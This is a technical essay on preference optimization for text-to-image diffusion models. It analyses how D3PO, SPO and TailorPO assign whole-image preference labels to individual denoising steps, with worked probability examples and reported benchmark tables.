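A latent whose continuations average 6.0 on the aesthetic scale may end in an image that scores 5.6, while a latent whose continuations average 5.7 ends in an image that scores 5.9. The worse latent then receives the label "preferred".

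From this they conclude that a single image's score is insufficient to represent the quality of an intermediate step. That is true of any one comparison, but a single score is still an unbiased estimate of the expected score. The randomness of the later steps (the variance $v$ in Proposition 2 of Yang and colleagues) therefore makes the label noisy but not systematically wrong.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the objection with pairs of chains. Their figure shows scores from the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward for both the intermediate latents and the finished images. In some pairs, the chain with the higher-scoring intermediate latent ends with the lower-scoring image. They write that the intermediate and final rankings "can sometimes conflict" but don't report how often this happens.

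Some of these reversals may come from the way they scored the latents. They applied the reward model to the predicted clean image, as a quick approximation of the average score over all continuations. In an appendix, they checked this approximation on 100 latents at each of four points in a 20-step chain by generating 100 finished images from each latent and averaging their scores. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, the estimated aesthetic score was off by 5.5% on average with 12 steps to go (0.3 points on a score of about 5.8), and by 0.5% with one step to go. Two latents for the same prompt could easily differ by less than 0.3 points, so their estimated order could be wrong.

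### What the steps add up to

Both objections become clearer with a definition of how much each step contributed. Rafailov and colleagues' original derivation of DPO has nothing to say about this, since it treats the whole output as one decision. For a chain, start from the finished image, whose value is its score, and work backwards:

$$V(x_0)=r(x_0,c),\qquad V(x_t)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{x_{t-1}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{V(x_{t-1})/\beta}\Big]$$

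This $V(x_t)$ is the $\beta\log Z(x_t)$ that D3PO's derivation leaves out. With a large $\beta$, it becomes the ordinary expected score. The best model under the usual penalty for leaving the reference model then satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}=V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)$$

The right side is the step's contribution, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. The best model makes a step more probable than the reference model does if the step raised the value, and less probable if the step lowered it.

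Adding up the contributions along a chain, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)\big]=r(x_0,c)-V(x_T)$$

Two invented three-step chains start from the same noise, with a value of 5.0. In the first, the value goes to 5.6, then 5.4, then 6.0, so the steps contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6. In the second, it goes to 5.1, then 5.3, then 5.5, so the steps contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The first chain wins by 0.5, although its middle step was worse than the second chain's by 0.4.

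For two chains from the same $x_T$, the starting values cancel. With the best model in place of $p_\theta$, the log-ratio differences $\Delta_t$ therefore satisfy

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t=r(x_0^w,c)-r(x_0^l,c)$$

The judge's choice is evidence that this sum is positive, but it doesn't imply that any particular term is. D3PO's loss still pushes every term up, including the middle term in the invented pair, which should be −0.4.

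*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relation for language models, where each step chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). This version also allows for a reward at each step, which is added to the difference in values. The starting value cancels only if both sequences begin in the same state. Two answers to one prompt do, and so do D3PO's chains, which share their starting noise. If chains start from different noise, the difference between their starting values stays in the sum.

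Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO on whole answers can represent any assignment of rewards to tokens, so a single label for an answer doesn't force the model to give every token the same credit. They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post asking whether to negotiate a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management, and computed the log-ratio of every token. The wrong tokens had low log-ratios, and the log-ratios of the other tokens hardly changed.

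So a loss on the sum can lead a model to identify the faulty part of an answer, at least in the examples they inspected. They describe this evidence as qualitative. The experiment concerns text, though an appendix extends many of the theoretical results to diffusion models.

### Two illustrations

The size of the problem depends on how the final score divides among the steps. Two invented cases give an idea of the numbers.

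In the first, an early step determines the layout, which is worth 2 or 0, and a late step determines the texture, which is worth 1 or 0. A fair coin decides each, and the judge always picks the image with the higher total. Among pairs whose textures differ, half have equally good layouts, and the image with the better texture wins. In a quarter, the image with the better texture also has the better layout and wins. In the remaining quarter, it has the worse layout and loses by 2 to 1, so the winner has the worse texture in 25% of these pairs.

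The label for the layout step is never wrong when the layouts differ, because the texture can't outweigh the layout. The label for the texture step is always right when the layouts are equal, but no better than chance when they differ.

The second case has many steps. Let $d_t$ be the winner's contribution at step $t$ minus the loser's, except that we don't yet know which chain will win, so its sign is open. Suppose that these differences are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that the chain with the larger total wins. If step $t$ accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance of the total, then $r$ is the correlation between $d_t$ and the total, and the two have the same sign with probability

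$$P(\text{label correct})=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

A step with half the variance has $r=0.707$, and its label is right 75% of the time. With 20 equal steps, $r=\sqrt{1/20}=0.224$, and each label is right 57% of the time, so on average eight or nine of the 20 steps in a pair have the wrong label. Taken literally, the shared-label assumption requires all 20 differences to favour the winner, which would happen in about one pair in 500,000.

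The assumption of a fixed share for each step has some justification. If $V$ is the ordinary expected score under the model that generates the chains, the contributions in a chain are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the final score. Treating the contributions as independent and normally distributed is a further simplification.

Larger differences are more likely to have the right label. With 20 equal steps, a difference of one standard deviation has the right label 59% of the time, and a difference of two standard deviations 68%. The label is therefore least reliable for small differences, where an error matters least. Human inconsistency makes the label less reliable, because it acts like an additional random contribution to the total. If it has as much variance as the scores, the label for an average step is right 55% of the time instead of 57%.

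These rates are for steps, whereas the figure by Ren and colleagues compares latents. After 10 of 20 equal steps, the chain that will win already has the more valuable latent 75% of the time, and after 19 steps it does 93% of the time. At either point, the label on the next step is right only 57% of the time. Finding few reversals between late latents and finished images would therefore not show that the late steps had the right labels.

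A researcher could estimate the real error rate with the method in the appendix of Ren and colleagues' paper. They would save every latent of two chains, generate many finished images from each latent, and use the average scores to calculate each step's contribution. With 20-step chains and 100 continuations from each latent, this would take about 1,000 times as much computation as generating the two original images. Even with 100 continuations, if the steps contributed equally, the standard error for an early step would be more than half as large as a typical contribution.

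### Errors from earlier and later steps

At any step, the difference between the final scores has three parts:

$$r(x_0^w)-r(x_0^l)=\underbrace{V(x_t^w)-V(x_t^l)}_{\text{lead before the step}}+\;d_t\;+\underbrace{\big[r(x_0^w)-V(x_{t-1}^w)\big]-\big[r(x_0^l)-V(x_{t-1}^l)\big]}_{\text{what later steps add}}$$

The step label should reflect $d_t$. The lead is what the earlier steps contributed (plus any difference in starting value), and the last part is what the later steps contributed. The label is wrong when the lead and the last part together outweigh $d_t$ in the opposite direction.

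In the cat and dog example, the error comes from earlier steps, because a lead in layout outweighed a deficit in texture. The single-sample objection concerns errors from later steps. Both chains in D3PO start from the same noise, so neither has a lead at the first step, and a wrong label there must come from later steps or the judge. No steps follow the last one, so a wrong label there must come from the lead or the judge.

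With 20 equal steps, the label is equally unreliable everywhere, but a cure that works at one end of the chain does nothing at the other:

| Step | Whole-image label | Without the lead | Without later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Tenth | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Last | 57% | 100% | 57% |

Each percentage is the probability that a label is correct. Starting both continuations from the same latent removes any lead one had from earlier steps. Judging the step by the value of the latent it reaches, if that value can be estimated, removes the effect of later steps. In the middle of the chain, either change alone raises the probability by only three percentage points, while both together would make every label correct in this model.

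An experiment by Ren and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with several versions of their method. One version ranked intermediate latents by estimated value but did not draw the compared latents from the same predecessor, which reduces the effect of later steps but keeps any lead one latent had from earlier steps. This version raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.40, about the same as the 6.46 they report for D3PO with whole-image labels. When the compared latents also came from the same predecessor, the score rose to 6.69.

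This fits the idea that better labels help little as long as the lead remains, but the evidence is thin. The two step-ranking results come from runs with one random seed, while the D3PO figure averages three seeds. Starting from the same latent also changes the gradient's direction, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement.

### When the errors average out

The best argument for whole-image labels is that they can work even if they misjudge some steps. If the better of two steps is labelled "preferred" more than half the time, the average over many pairs favours it.

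Less accurate labels mean that more data is needed. Suppose someone wanted to know which of two steps was better and could see only whole-image labels from independent pairs. If each label were right 75% of the time, the majority of nine labels would be right with a probability of 95%. If each were right 57% of the time, reaching the same probability would take about 130 labels. D3PO can't repeat a comparison this way, because latents practically never recur.

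The errors also make the learned differences too small. If the judge in the layout and texture example follows the Bradley-Terry model instead of always choosing the higher total, the image with the better texture wins 67% of the time among pairs with different textures. If the model treats texture the same way whatever the layout, a loss on the texture step alone is minimized at a difference of $\log(0.67/0.33)\approx0.71$ between good and bad texture, while the true difference is 1. For layout, the learned difference is 1.83 instead of 2. Both learned differences have the right sign, but the one for texture shrinks more because layout has more influence on which image wins.

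Yang and colleagues found that such labels are good enough to train on. In tests where a computed score replaced the human judge, they generated 80 images in each of 400 epochs and labelled pairs only by which image scored higher. The scores were file size, which they tried both to reduce and to increase, and the LAION aesthetic score. Their method, D3PO, did nearly as well as methods that used the scores themselves. This shows that the average signal is strong enough to improve the model. It doesn't show that mislabelled steps are harmless, because DDPO, one of the methods compared, also derives its training signal for every step from the final score.

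The defence is weaker when the quality of a step depends on the latent it starts from. Suppose a layout is equally likely to be elaborate, worth 2, or plain, worth 0. A clean texture is worth 1 and a messy one is worth 0. Elaborate layouts are harder to finish well, so a clean texture follows 20% of them and 80% of plain ones. The judge again always chooses the image with the higher total, and ties get no label.

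An elaborate layout now beats a plain one regardless of texture, and elaborate layouts usually have messy textures. Among pairs whose textures differ, the winner has the worse texture 64% of the time. More data would only make this figure more precise.

Even so, a model trained on fresh samples of its own starts in the right direction. That direction depends on how the two textures compare from the same kind of latent. After an elaborate layout, a clean texture wins 90% of its comparisons and ties the rest, while a messy one wins 50%, ties 40% and loses 10%. The win rate minus the loss rate is 0.9 for clean and 0.4 for messy, so the clean texture correctly ranks higher.

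The messy texture occurs four times as often, however, so it receives more upward pushes in total: $0.8\times0.4=0.32$, against $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ for the clean one. Whether this matters depends on the model in training. If the model adjusts the log-odds of a clean texture, a push towards one outcome has an effect in proportion to the probability of the other. For a model that itself produces clean textures 20% of the time after an elaborate layout, the net effect is

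$$0.18\times0.8-0.32\times0.2=+0.08$$

which favours the clean texture. The frequent outcome gets more pushes, but each has less effect, and the two exactly offset each other. This is the policy-gradient argument for fresh samples at work.

Now give the same labelled pairs to another model, which produces clean and messy textures equally often. The net effect is

$$0.18\times0.5-0.32\times0.5=-0.07$$

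and training makes the messy texture more likely. The labels are the same, but they come with the frequencies of a model other than the one in training, so the offset fails.

Diffusion-DPO is closer to this second situation, because it normally trains on a fixed collection. Liang and colleagues note that the pairs in one such collection, Pick-a-Pic, come from various diffusion models. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished images instead of replaying the original steps, so the calculation doesn't carry over exactly, but the imbalance is of the same kind. If the winners in the collection tend to combine strong layouts with poor textures, training will mostly present poor textures as the preferred way to complete a strong layout.

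A loss on the whole chain would start with the same mistake, because its first update points in the same direction as that of the step losses, but it could recover later. As the model learned to favour elaborate layouts, the layout term would account for the wins of elaborate images over plain ones, and those pairs would lose most of their weight. The model would then learn about texture mainly from pairs with the same layout, in which the clean texture always wins. A loss on the texture step alone has no layout term, so the wins of elaborate images keep training the model to favour their texture.

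## What changes when the compared continuations start from the same latent?

A strong layout can lead the model to favour a poor texture only if the two textures in a pair follow different layouts. A method can prevent this by comparing only continuations of one latent, which differ only in the newest draw. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) do this with SPO in *Step-aware Preference Optimization*, an earlier version of their paper on aesthetic post-training, and Ren and colleagues do it with TailorPO. In both papers, scores were lower when the compared latents came from separate chains. The two methods differ in which continuation the chain follows after each comparison, and the tests of SPO seem to be evidence against TailorPO's choice.

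### The gradient with two latents and with one

Ren and colleagues have an argument for sharing the latent that doesn't depend on how accurate the labels are. It starts from the gradient of a single Gaussian step. Let $J(x_t)=\partial\mu_\theta(x_t)/\partial\theta$ be the network's sensitivity at $x_t$, which is how far the predicted mean there moves when each parameter changes slightly. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,J(x_t)^{\top}\big(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

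so raising the probability of a draw pulls the predicted mean towards it. D3PO's loss for one step raises the preferred draw and lowers the other. Apart from a positive factor, gradient descent therefore changes the parameters by

$$J(x_t^w)^{\top}\big(x_{t-1}^w-\mu_\theta(x_t^w)\big)-J(x_t^l)^{\top}\big(x_{t-1}^l-\mu_\theta(x_t^l)\big)$$

If the sensitivities at the two latents are nearly equal, they become a common factor $J^{\top}$ and the rest can be regrouped:

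$$J^{\top}\Big[\big(x_{t-1}^w-x_{t-1}^l\big)+\big(\mu_\theta(x_t^l)-\mu_\theta(x_t^w)\big)\Big]$$

The difference between the draws points towards the preferred draw. The difference between the predicted means points towards the dispreferred side, and Ren and colleagues conclude that this weakens training. When both draws come from the same latent, they share one predicted mean, so the difference between the means is zero and only the difference between the draws remains.

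In one dimension, suppose the preferred chain's latent has a predicted mean of 3 and the other chain's latent has a predicted mean of 1. The sampler draws 3.2 from the first and 1.5 from the second. The draws differ by 1.7 and the means by 2, so the update is proportional to 1.7 − 2 = −0.3. The original form, which subtracts each mean from its own draw, gives the same result, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Training then lowers both predicted means, even though the preferred draw was higher. If both draws had come from the same latent, the update would have been proportional to +1.7, whatever the predicted mean was.

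### How far the gradient argument holds

The example depends on the sensitivities being similar. Let the overlap $s$ be how far the predicted mean moves at one latent when a parameter change moves it by 1 at the other. Up to a shared scale factor, the winner's mean then moves by $0.2-0.5s$ and the loser's by $0.2s-0.5$. With $s=1$, both move by −0.3. With $s=0$, the winner's mean moves by +0.2 and the loser's by −0.5, which matches the label. The winner's mean moves the wrong way only if $s$ exceeds 0.4.

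Ren and colleagues describe the condition as the two latents lying in the same linear subspace of the model, but don't measure how often it holds. D3PO's chains start from the same noise, so the sensitivities are probably most alike in the early steps. The predicted means are also closest in those steps, which makes the disputed term small.

Some evidence from Diffusion-DPO suggests that overlap between the two gradients matters in practice. *Diffusion-SDPO* reports that training can increase the prediction error on both the winning and losing images, even while the margin between them grows. To counter this, it scales the loser's gradient according to how well it aligns with the winner's. In the one-dimensional example with $s=1$, multiplying the loser's term by 0.4 would leave the winner's mean unchanged.

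The pull towards the loser's mean is less real than the regrouped formula suggests, however. Each draw is a predicted mean plus noise, $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t)+\sigma_t z$, if the model in training also generated the chains. The difference between the draws therefore already contains the difference between the means, and the disputed term merely takes it out again. What remains in the bracket is

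$$\sigma_t\,(z^w-z^l)$$

and this holds for two latents as well as for one. In the example, the winner's step had noise of +0.2 and the loser's +0.5. If higher numbers are better, the loser took the better step from a worse latent. The update has the wrong sign because the label is wrong for this step, which is the problem of the lead again.

Sharing the latent helps because it changes which draw counts as the winner's. Suppose $\sigma_t=1$ and the judge always prefers the higher draw. If separate latents give predicted means of 3 and 1, the update has the wrong sign in 42% of pairs, though its average over many pairs is +0.42. With a shared latent, the sign is always right and the average is +1.13. With separate latents, the average is positive however far apart the means are, but it shrinks quickly, to only +0.02 at a distance of 4. The gradient argument is about single pairs, so it doesn't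 show that D3PO trains in the wrong direction on average, but it does show how weak the useful part of the signal becomes when one latent is much better than the other.

A one-dimensional example also exaggerates the conflict between the two draws. A Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent for a 512 × 512 image has 16,384 coordinates, and two independent noise vectors in that space are almost perpendicular. If the network could adjust every coordinate separately, training on a pair would nearly always make the winner's draw more probable and the loser's less probable, even with $s=1$.

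Even with a shared latent, most of the update is noise because the latent has so many dimensions. If the score depends on a single direction, a correctly labelled pair moves the mean along it by 1.13$\sigma_t$ on average, but the whole vector $\sigma_t(z^w-z^l)$ has a length of about 181$\sigma_t$. The useful part emerges only after averaging over many pairs. *A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise finds that SPO's gradient estimates contain substantial noise, and that SPO gives later steps too little weight.

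A shared latent has two further advantages. The factor $Z(x_t)$ missing from D3PO's derivation cancels at every step, not only at the first. The predicted mean also cancels in the difference between the draws, even if the model has changed since sampling. With two latents, the means cancel only if that change moved both by the same amount.

### SPO: four candidates and a random continuation

SPO builds its pairs while it generates an image. Liang and colleagues use the random sampler with $\eta=1$ and 20 steps, and the procedure is as follows:

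1. Take a prompt and draw the starting noise $x_T$.
2. From the current latent $x_t$, draw $k=4$ candidates for $x_{t-1}$.
3. Score the four with a preference model trained on noisy images. The highest becomes the winner $x_{t-1}^w$ and the lowest the loser $x_{t-1}^l$.
4. Pick one of the four at random, regardless of its score, and continue from it.

After sampling, the model trains on the stored pairs with D3PO's step loss, but with the same $x_t$ in all four probabilities. Liang and colleagues trained on 4,000 prompts for about ten epochs with $\beta=10$. At the noisiest steps, where the preference model is unreliable, they treated the candidates as tied.

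Because the fourth step picks one of the four independent draws at random, regardless of score, the chosen latent has the same distribution as a single draw. SPO therefore trains on the same distribution of latents that the model produces in normal generation.

Liang and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the choice of pair on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (HPSv2 scores are multiplied by 100 here):

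| Candidates and pair | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| 2 candidates | 21.37 | 26.56 | 0.32 | 5.71 |
| 4, best against worst | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.89 |
| 4, random pair | 21.21 | 26.51 | 0.17 | 5.80 |
| 8, best against worst | 21.19 | 27.62 | 0.42 | 5.61 |

They chose four candidates, arguing that more candidates give a clearer contrast, but that the worst of eight tends to be worse than what the original model normally produces, so pushing the model away from it teaches little. The scores only partly support this. PickScore and the aesthetic score are highest with four candidates, while HPSv2 and ImageReward are highest with eight. SPO's preference model is a modified PickScore, so PickScore is the least independent of the four metrics.

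The table's rows for a random pair from four independent candidates and for a pair of two candidates should be nearly identical, because the pairs have the same distribution and the continuation is an ordinary draw in both cases. But the runs differ by 0.16 on PickScore, 0.16 on ImageReward and 0.08 on the aesthetic score. If the runs differed in nothing else, these gaps roughly measure how much the results vary by chance. Using the best and worst candidates instead of a random pair gives an advantage at most slightly larger than these gaps on any measure, and on HPSv2 the random pair scores marginally higher.

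### Several steps between comparisons

Two candidates that differ by a single draw may look almost the same. Liang and colleagues found this a particular problem with SDXL, so they let the candidates run for several steps before comparing them. The sampler generates $k$ separate continuations of $j$ inner steps each from the shared latent $x_t$. The preference model ranks the latents they end in, and the chain continues from one of these latents, chosen at random. With four inner steps, a 20-step chain allows five such comparisons.

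Most of SPO's gain on SDXL was already there without this extension:

| Inner steps | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 21.95 | 26.95 | 0.54 | 5.95 |
| 1 | 22.85 | 31.37 | 1.01 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 22.84 | 31.17 | 1.01 | 6.27 |
| 3 | 22.94 | 31.55 | 1.08 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 23.06 | 31.80 | 1.08 | 6.36 |
| 5 | 23.03 | 31.23 | 0.97 | 6.42 |
| 6 | 22.95 | 30.57 | 0.98 | 6.39 |

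One inner step achieves 81% to 99% of the gain from four, depending on the judge. The remaining differences are about as large as those between the two equivalent runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The extension also brings back the credit assignment problem. The candidates no longer share a latent after the first inner step, and a preference between their endpoints doesn't show which of the four steps made one better. If the loss applies that preference to each inner step separately, it repeats the shared-label assumption on a small scale. A whole-chain loss over the four inner steps would avoid this.

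Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) don't say in their paper which of the two losses they use. Their equations cover only a single draw from $x_t$, and they write out no loss for the inner steps. The instructions for their released code don't give one either, so the answer has to come from the training script. The name of the SDXL configuration in those instructions indicates two candidates and three inner steps. The paper's main SDXL result is from the run with four inner steps, although its description of the set-up gives about three.

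Even if the label is spread over the inner steps, it should be much more accurate than D3PO's. Suppose the steps make equal, independent, normally distributed contributions and the preference model judges the end latents perfectly. With two candidates, each step's label is then right 70% of the time for three inner steps and 67% for four, compared with 57% for a label spread over 20 steps. Taking the best and worst of four candidates raises the figure for four inner steps to about 79%, because a larger difference between the end latents is better evidence about each step.

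### TailorPO: two candidates and the better one continues

TailorPO draws two candidates from $x_t$ instead of four and ranks them by the estimated scores of their finished images. It then updates the model with SPO's loss and continues from the winner. Ren and colleagues generate images in 20 steps but train at only five of them, $t=20$, 16, 12, 8 and 4.

An optional addition, TailorPO-G, widens the gap between the two candidates. Ren and colleagues introduced it because candidates from one latent become more alike as the chain proceeds. It moves the winner in the direction in which its estimated score $r_t$ rises:

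$$x_{t-1}^{+}=x_{t-1}^w-\eta_t\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}^w}\big(r_{\text{high}}-r_t(c,x_{t-1}^w)\big)^2$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the strength of the push (unrelated to the sampler's $\eta$) and $r_{\text{high}}$ is a target slightly above the current score. If the target is always 0.5 above the current score, the formula reduces to adding $\eta_t$ times the gradient of the score. The moved latent replaces the winner only if its estimated score has risen. In a check on 100 latents with this target, the push raised the estimated score in 83% of cases at the first step and in 97% to 99% at the later steps.

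The push needs a differentiable reward model, which rules out rewards such as file size. It also means that the winner is no longer a draw from the model. The gradient contains the difference between the two draws plus a term that increases the reward model's score. That term gives the update a useful direction that random noise rarely provides, but it also makes the reward model's quirks easier to exploit.

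The results of the push are mixed. Averaged over three runs, it raised the aesthetic score from 6.66 to 6.96 when that score was the training target. In a separate comparison with one random seed, the gain was smaller, from 6.69 to 6.78. With HPSv2 as the target, the HPSv2 score fell from 28.37 to 28.03. A stronger push isn't reliably better. Increasing $\eta_t$ from 0.2 to 0.5 at all steps raised the aesthetic score from 6.97 to 7.07 but lowered ImageReward from 1.35 to 0.71.

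### Where should the chain continue?

The largest effect in Liang and colleagues' tests came from the choice of the next latent. They tried each possibility on Stable Diffusion 1.5, along with a version that takes all its candidates from separate chains:

| Next latent | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| Separate chains | 20.63 | 24.37 | −0.03 | 5.44 |
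| The winner | 17.87 | 11.31 | −2.27 | 3.96 |
| The loser | 19.36 | 18.63 | −1.37 | 5.34 |
| A random candidate | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.89 |

With separate chains, SPO kept only 11% to 41% of its gain over the original model, depending on the judge. Sharing the latent also helped in the corresponding test by Ren and colleagues, but it made less difference there. Separate chains kept about two thirds of the gain in both the aesthetic score and ImageReward. ImageReward rose from 0.65 to 0.98 with separate chains and to 1.16 with a shared latent.

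Always continuing from the winner, or always from the loser, made the model worse than before training. The decline is many times larger than the differences between SPO's two equivalent runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Liang and colleagues suggest that always following the winner biases training towards intermediate images that the preference model likes more than usual, and always following the loser does the reverse.

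TailorPO nevertheless continues from the winner, and Ren and colleagues report that the aesthetic score rose from 5.79 to 6.66. The prompts can't explain the difference. Ren and colleagues first used simple prompts about animals, but they also trained on 4,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts that Liang and colleagues had selected and report a score of 6.05, compared with the 5.37 that Liang and colleagues measured for the original model.

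The amount of selection may explain more of it. In the model with 20 equal steps, the best of four candidates exceeds the average by 1.03 standard deviations of a single step's contribution. If the sampler picks the best candidate at all 20 steps, the chain's final value ends up 4.6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary chains. (If SPO's ties leave only 15 real choices, the figure is 3.5.) The late latents in training would then be ones that almost never occur when the model generates images normally.

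The better of two candidates exceeds the average by only 0.56 standard deviations of a step. If TailorPO selects only at its five training steps, the chain ends up 0.6 standard deviations above ordinary chains, which is well within the normal range. When Ren and colleagues trained at ten steps instead of five, results were worse on all three targets they tested. The aesthetic score, for example, fell from 6.74 to 6.61. That fits the explanation, but training at more steps changes other things too.

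This calculation can't fully explain the results, because it treats winners and losers symmetrically, and in SPO continuing from the winner did more damage than continuing from the loser on all four measures. Repeated selection may find latents that the preference model overrates. The two methods also score their candidates differently, and Liang and colleagues used a much larger $\beta$ than D3PO's 0.1, while Ren and colleagues mostly adopted D3PO's settings. Ren and colleagues don't report a run of TailorPO with a random continuation, and Liang and colleagues tested continuing from the winner only with four candidates. So neither paper shows which of these differences decides whether continuing from the winner is safe.

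### One finished image per candidate

A method could also start both candidates from the same latent, complete one image from each, and compare the finished images. This removes only the lead that one image may have from earlier steps. In the model with 20 equal steps, label accuracy rises from 57% to just 60% with ten steps to come, though it reaches 100% at the last step.

With ten steps left, averaging the scores of ten finished images from each candidate raises the accuracy to 75%, and averaging a hundred raises it to 90%. But labelling one step with ten images from each of two candidates takes 200 passes through the network, while D3PO labels all 20 steps with two complete chains, which take 40 passes.

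Choosing extreme candidates takes less computation than averaging several images per candidate. If the sampler completes one image from each of four candidates and the loss compares the candidates behind the best and worst images, the label is right 67% of the time. Averaging four images from each of two candidates is about as accurate, at 68%, but requires twice as many finished images. SPO and TailorPO avoid most of this computation by estimating the quality of the latents directly, so their labels are only as accurate as those estimates.

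### The price of sharing a latent

The pairs have to come from new sampling, because a collection of finished images such as Pick-a-Pic has no shared latents to return to. Both methods also depend on automatic scores, because people can't easily judge half-denoised candidates.

The extra computation is moderate. If scoring each candidate takes one pass through the network, an SPO chain with four candidates at every step takes nearly 80 passes, about twice as many as a pair of D3PO chains. Liang and colleagues trained SPO on four A100 GPUs for about 12 hours with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 29.5 hours with SDXL. Training the preference models took another 8 and 29 hours, respectively. If that also used four GPUs, the totals are 80 and 234 GPU-hours, compared with the 384 and 4,800 they give for Diffusion-DPO. They think the savings probably come from more accurate labels. But Diffusion-DPO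 also trained on more than 850,000 recorded pairs for SDXL, while SPO used only 4,000 prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Late in the chain, the candidates become very similar because the sampler adds less noise. With Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard noise schedule and 20 steps, $\sigma_t$ falls from about 0.6 near the start to about 0.04 near the end. A perfect reward model would label late steps correctly, but a real one has to rank two almost identical images, and its errors can easily exceed the difference between them. The inner steps of SPO and the gradient push of TailorPO-G are both meant to enlarge this difference.

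The model also learns little about layout from candidates that share a latent. Once the layout is settled, all candidates share it, so the comparisons concern only details. An early draw can still change the layout, but candidates are hardest to judge at those steps, and SPO discards comparisons at the noisiest steps as ties. In the CVPR version of their paper, Liang and colleagues present the focus on detail as an advantage because many small improvements add up to better-looking images. In the 2024 version, they had claimed better agreement with complex prompts than Diffusion-DPO. In the later abstract, they claim better aesthetics than existing DPO methods, but only that agreement with the prompt is no worse than the original model's.

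## How can a half-denoised image be judged?

Comparing two candidates from the same latent helps only if the better one can be identified while both are still partly noise. SPO uses a reward model trained on noisy images, TailorPO applies an ordinary reward model to the predicted clean image, and LPO turns the diffusion model itself into a judge. A fourth option is to finish many images from each candidate and average their scores, which is reliable but takes much more compute. The papers that introduced SPO, TailorPO and LPO don't report how often their judges correctly rank two candidates from the same latent. Tests from 2026 on other pairs suggest that a good judge can be surprisingly accurate on very noisy images, but LPO's judge does poorly in those tests.

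### SPO: a judge trained on noisy pairs

Liang and colleagues start from PickScore and continue its training on Pick-a-Pic v1, which has over 580,000 labelled pairs of finished images. For each pair, they choose a noise level at random, add the same noise to both images and keep the label that people gave to the clean pair. They then convert each noisy image into the predicted clean image, because PickScore learned from clean pictures. The judge also receives $t$, through added layers that leave PickScore's output unchanged at first. Its loss is

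$$\mathcal L_{\text{judge}}=-\log\rho\big(s(x_t^w,t,c)-s(x_t^l,t,c)\big)$$

where the score $s$ measures how well the judge's encoding of the image matches its encoding of the prompt.

This applies a whole-image label to noisy images, which Liang and colleagues criticise D3PO for doing. They acknowledge the assumption that the preferred image in a pair is still preferred when both images are noisy.

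SPO, however, uses the label to fit its judge, a scoring function, to hundreds of thousands of pairs, whereas D3PO uses it to decide which of two particular steps the generator should make more probable. SPO's loss is lowest when the judge's predicted probability that the first image won equals the actual chance, given what is still visible in both latents. If noise has hidden the detail that decided a comparison, the judge can't learn from that detail, and the detail's effects on the labels average out across pairs. The judge can therefore learn even if some noisy pairs don't keep the order of the finished images.

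The judge also does better in the earlier example of elaborate layouts with messy textures. A loss on the texture step alone had no term for the layout, but the judge scores layout and texture together. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry model, with 2 points for an elaborate layout and 1 for a clean texture, the judge can learn both values from the same unbalanced pairs. When it later compares two candidates with the same layout, the layout points cancel and the candidate with the clean texture scores higher. Liang and colleagues make a similar argument to explain how a judge trained on general preferences can improve details in particular.

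The training pairs still differ from those the judge later ranks. The two images in a Pick-a-Pic pair often have different layouts, while SPO's candidates usually differ by a single draw of noise. A scoring error too small to affect the ranking of two different layouts can decide the ranking of two almost identical images.

Liang and colleagues compared their judge with two simpler ones by using each to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 (HPSv2 scores are again multiplied by 100):

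| Judge used in training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.53 | 23.79 | −0.16 | 5.37 |
| Plain PickScore | 20.28 | 23.09 | −0.30 | 5.41 |
| SPO's judge without the timestep | 21.19 | 25.84 | 0.14 | 5.68 |
| SPO's judge | 21.43 | 26.45 | 0.17 | 5.89 |

Plain PickScore made the generator worse on three of the four measures, including PickScore itself. Without the timestep, SPO's judge still produced 60% to 90% of the full gain, so most of the benefit came from training on noisy pairs.

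The judge is also fairly slow to use. Scoring a candidate takes a pass through the diffusion model to predict the clean image, another through the decoder to produce pixels, and a third through the judge.

### TailorPO: scoring the predicted clean image

Ren and colleagues avoid training a judge by approximating the value of a latent with the score of the predicted clean image:

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t\big]\approx r\big(\hat x_0(x_t),c\big)$$

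With an ideal network, the predicted clean image is the average of all the images that could follow from $x_t$. The formula therefore replaces the average score with the score of the average image. Suppose a latent can lead to a cat on the left or a cat on the right, and either picture would score 6. Their average has two half-transparent cats and might score 4.

The size of the gap is roughly

$$\mathbb E\big[r(x_0,c)\mid x_t\big]-r\big(\hat x_0,c\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

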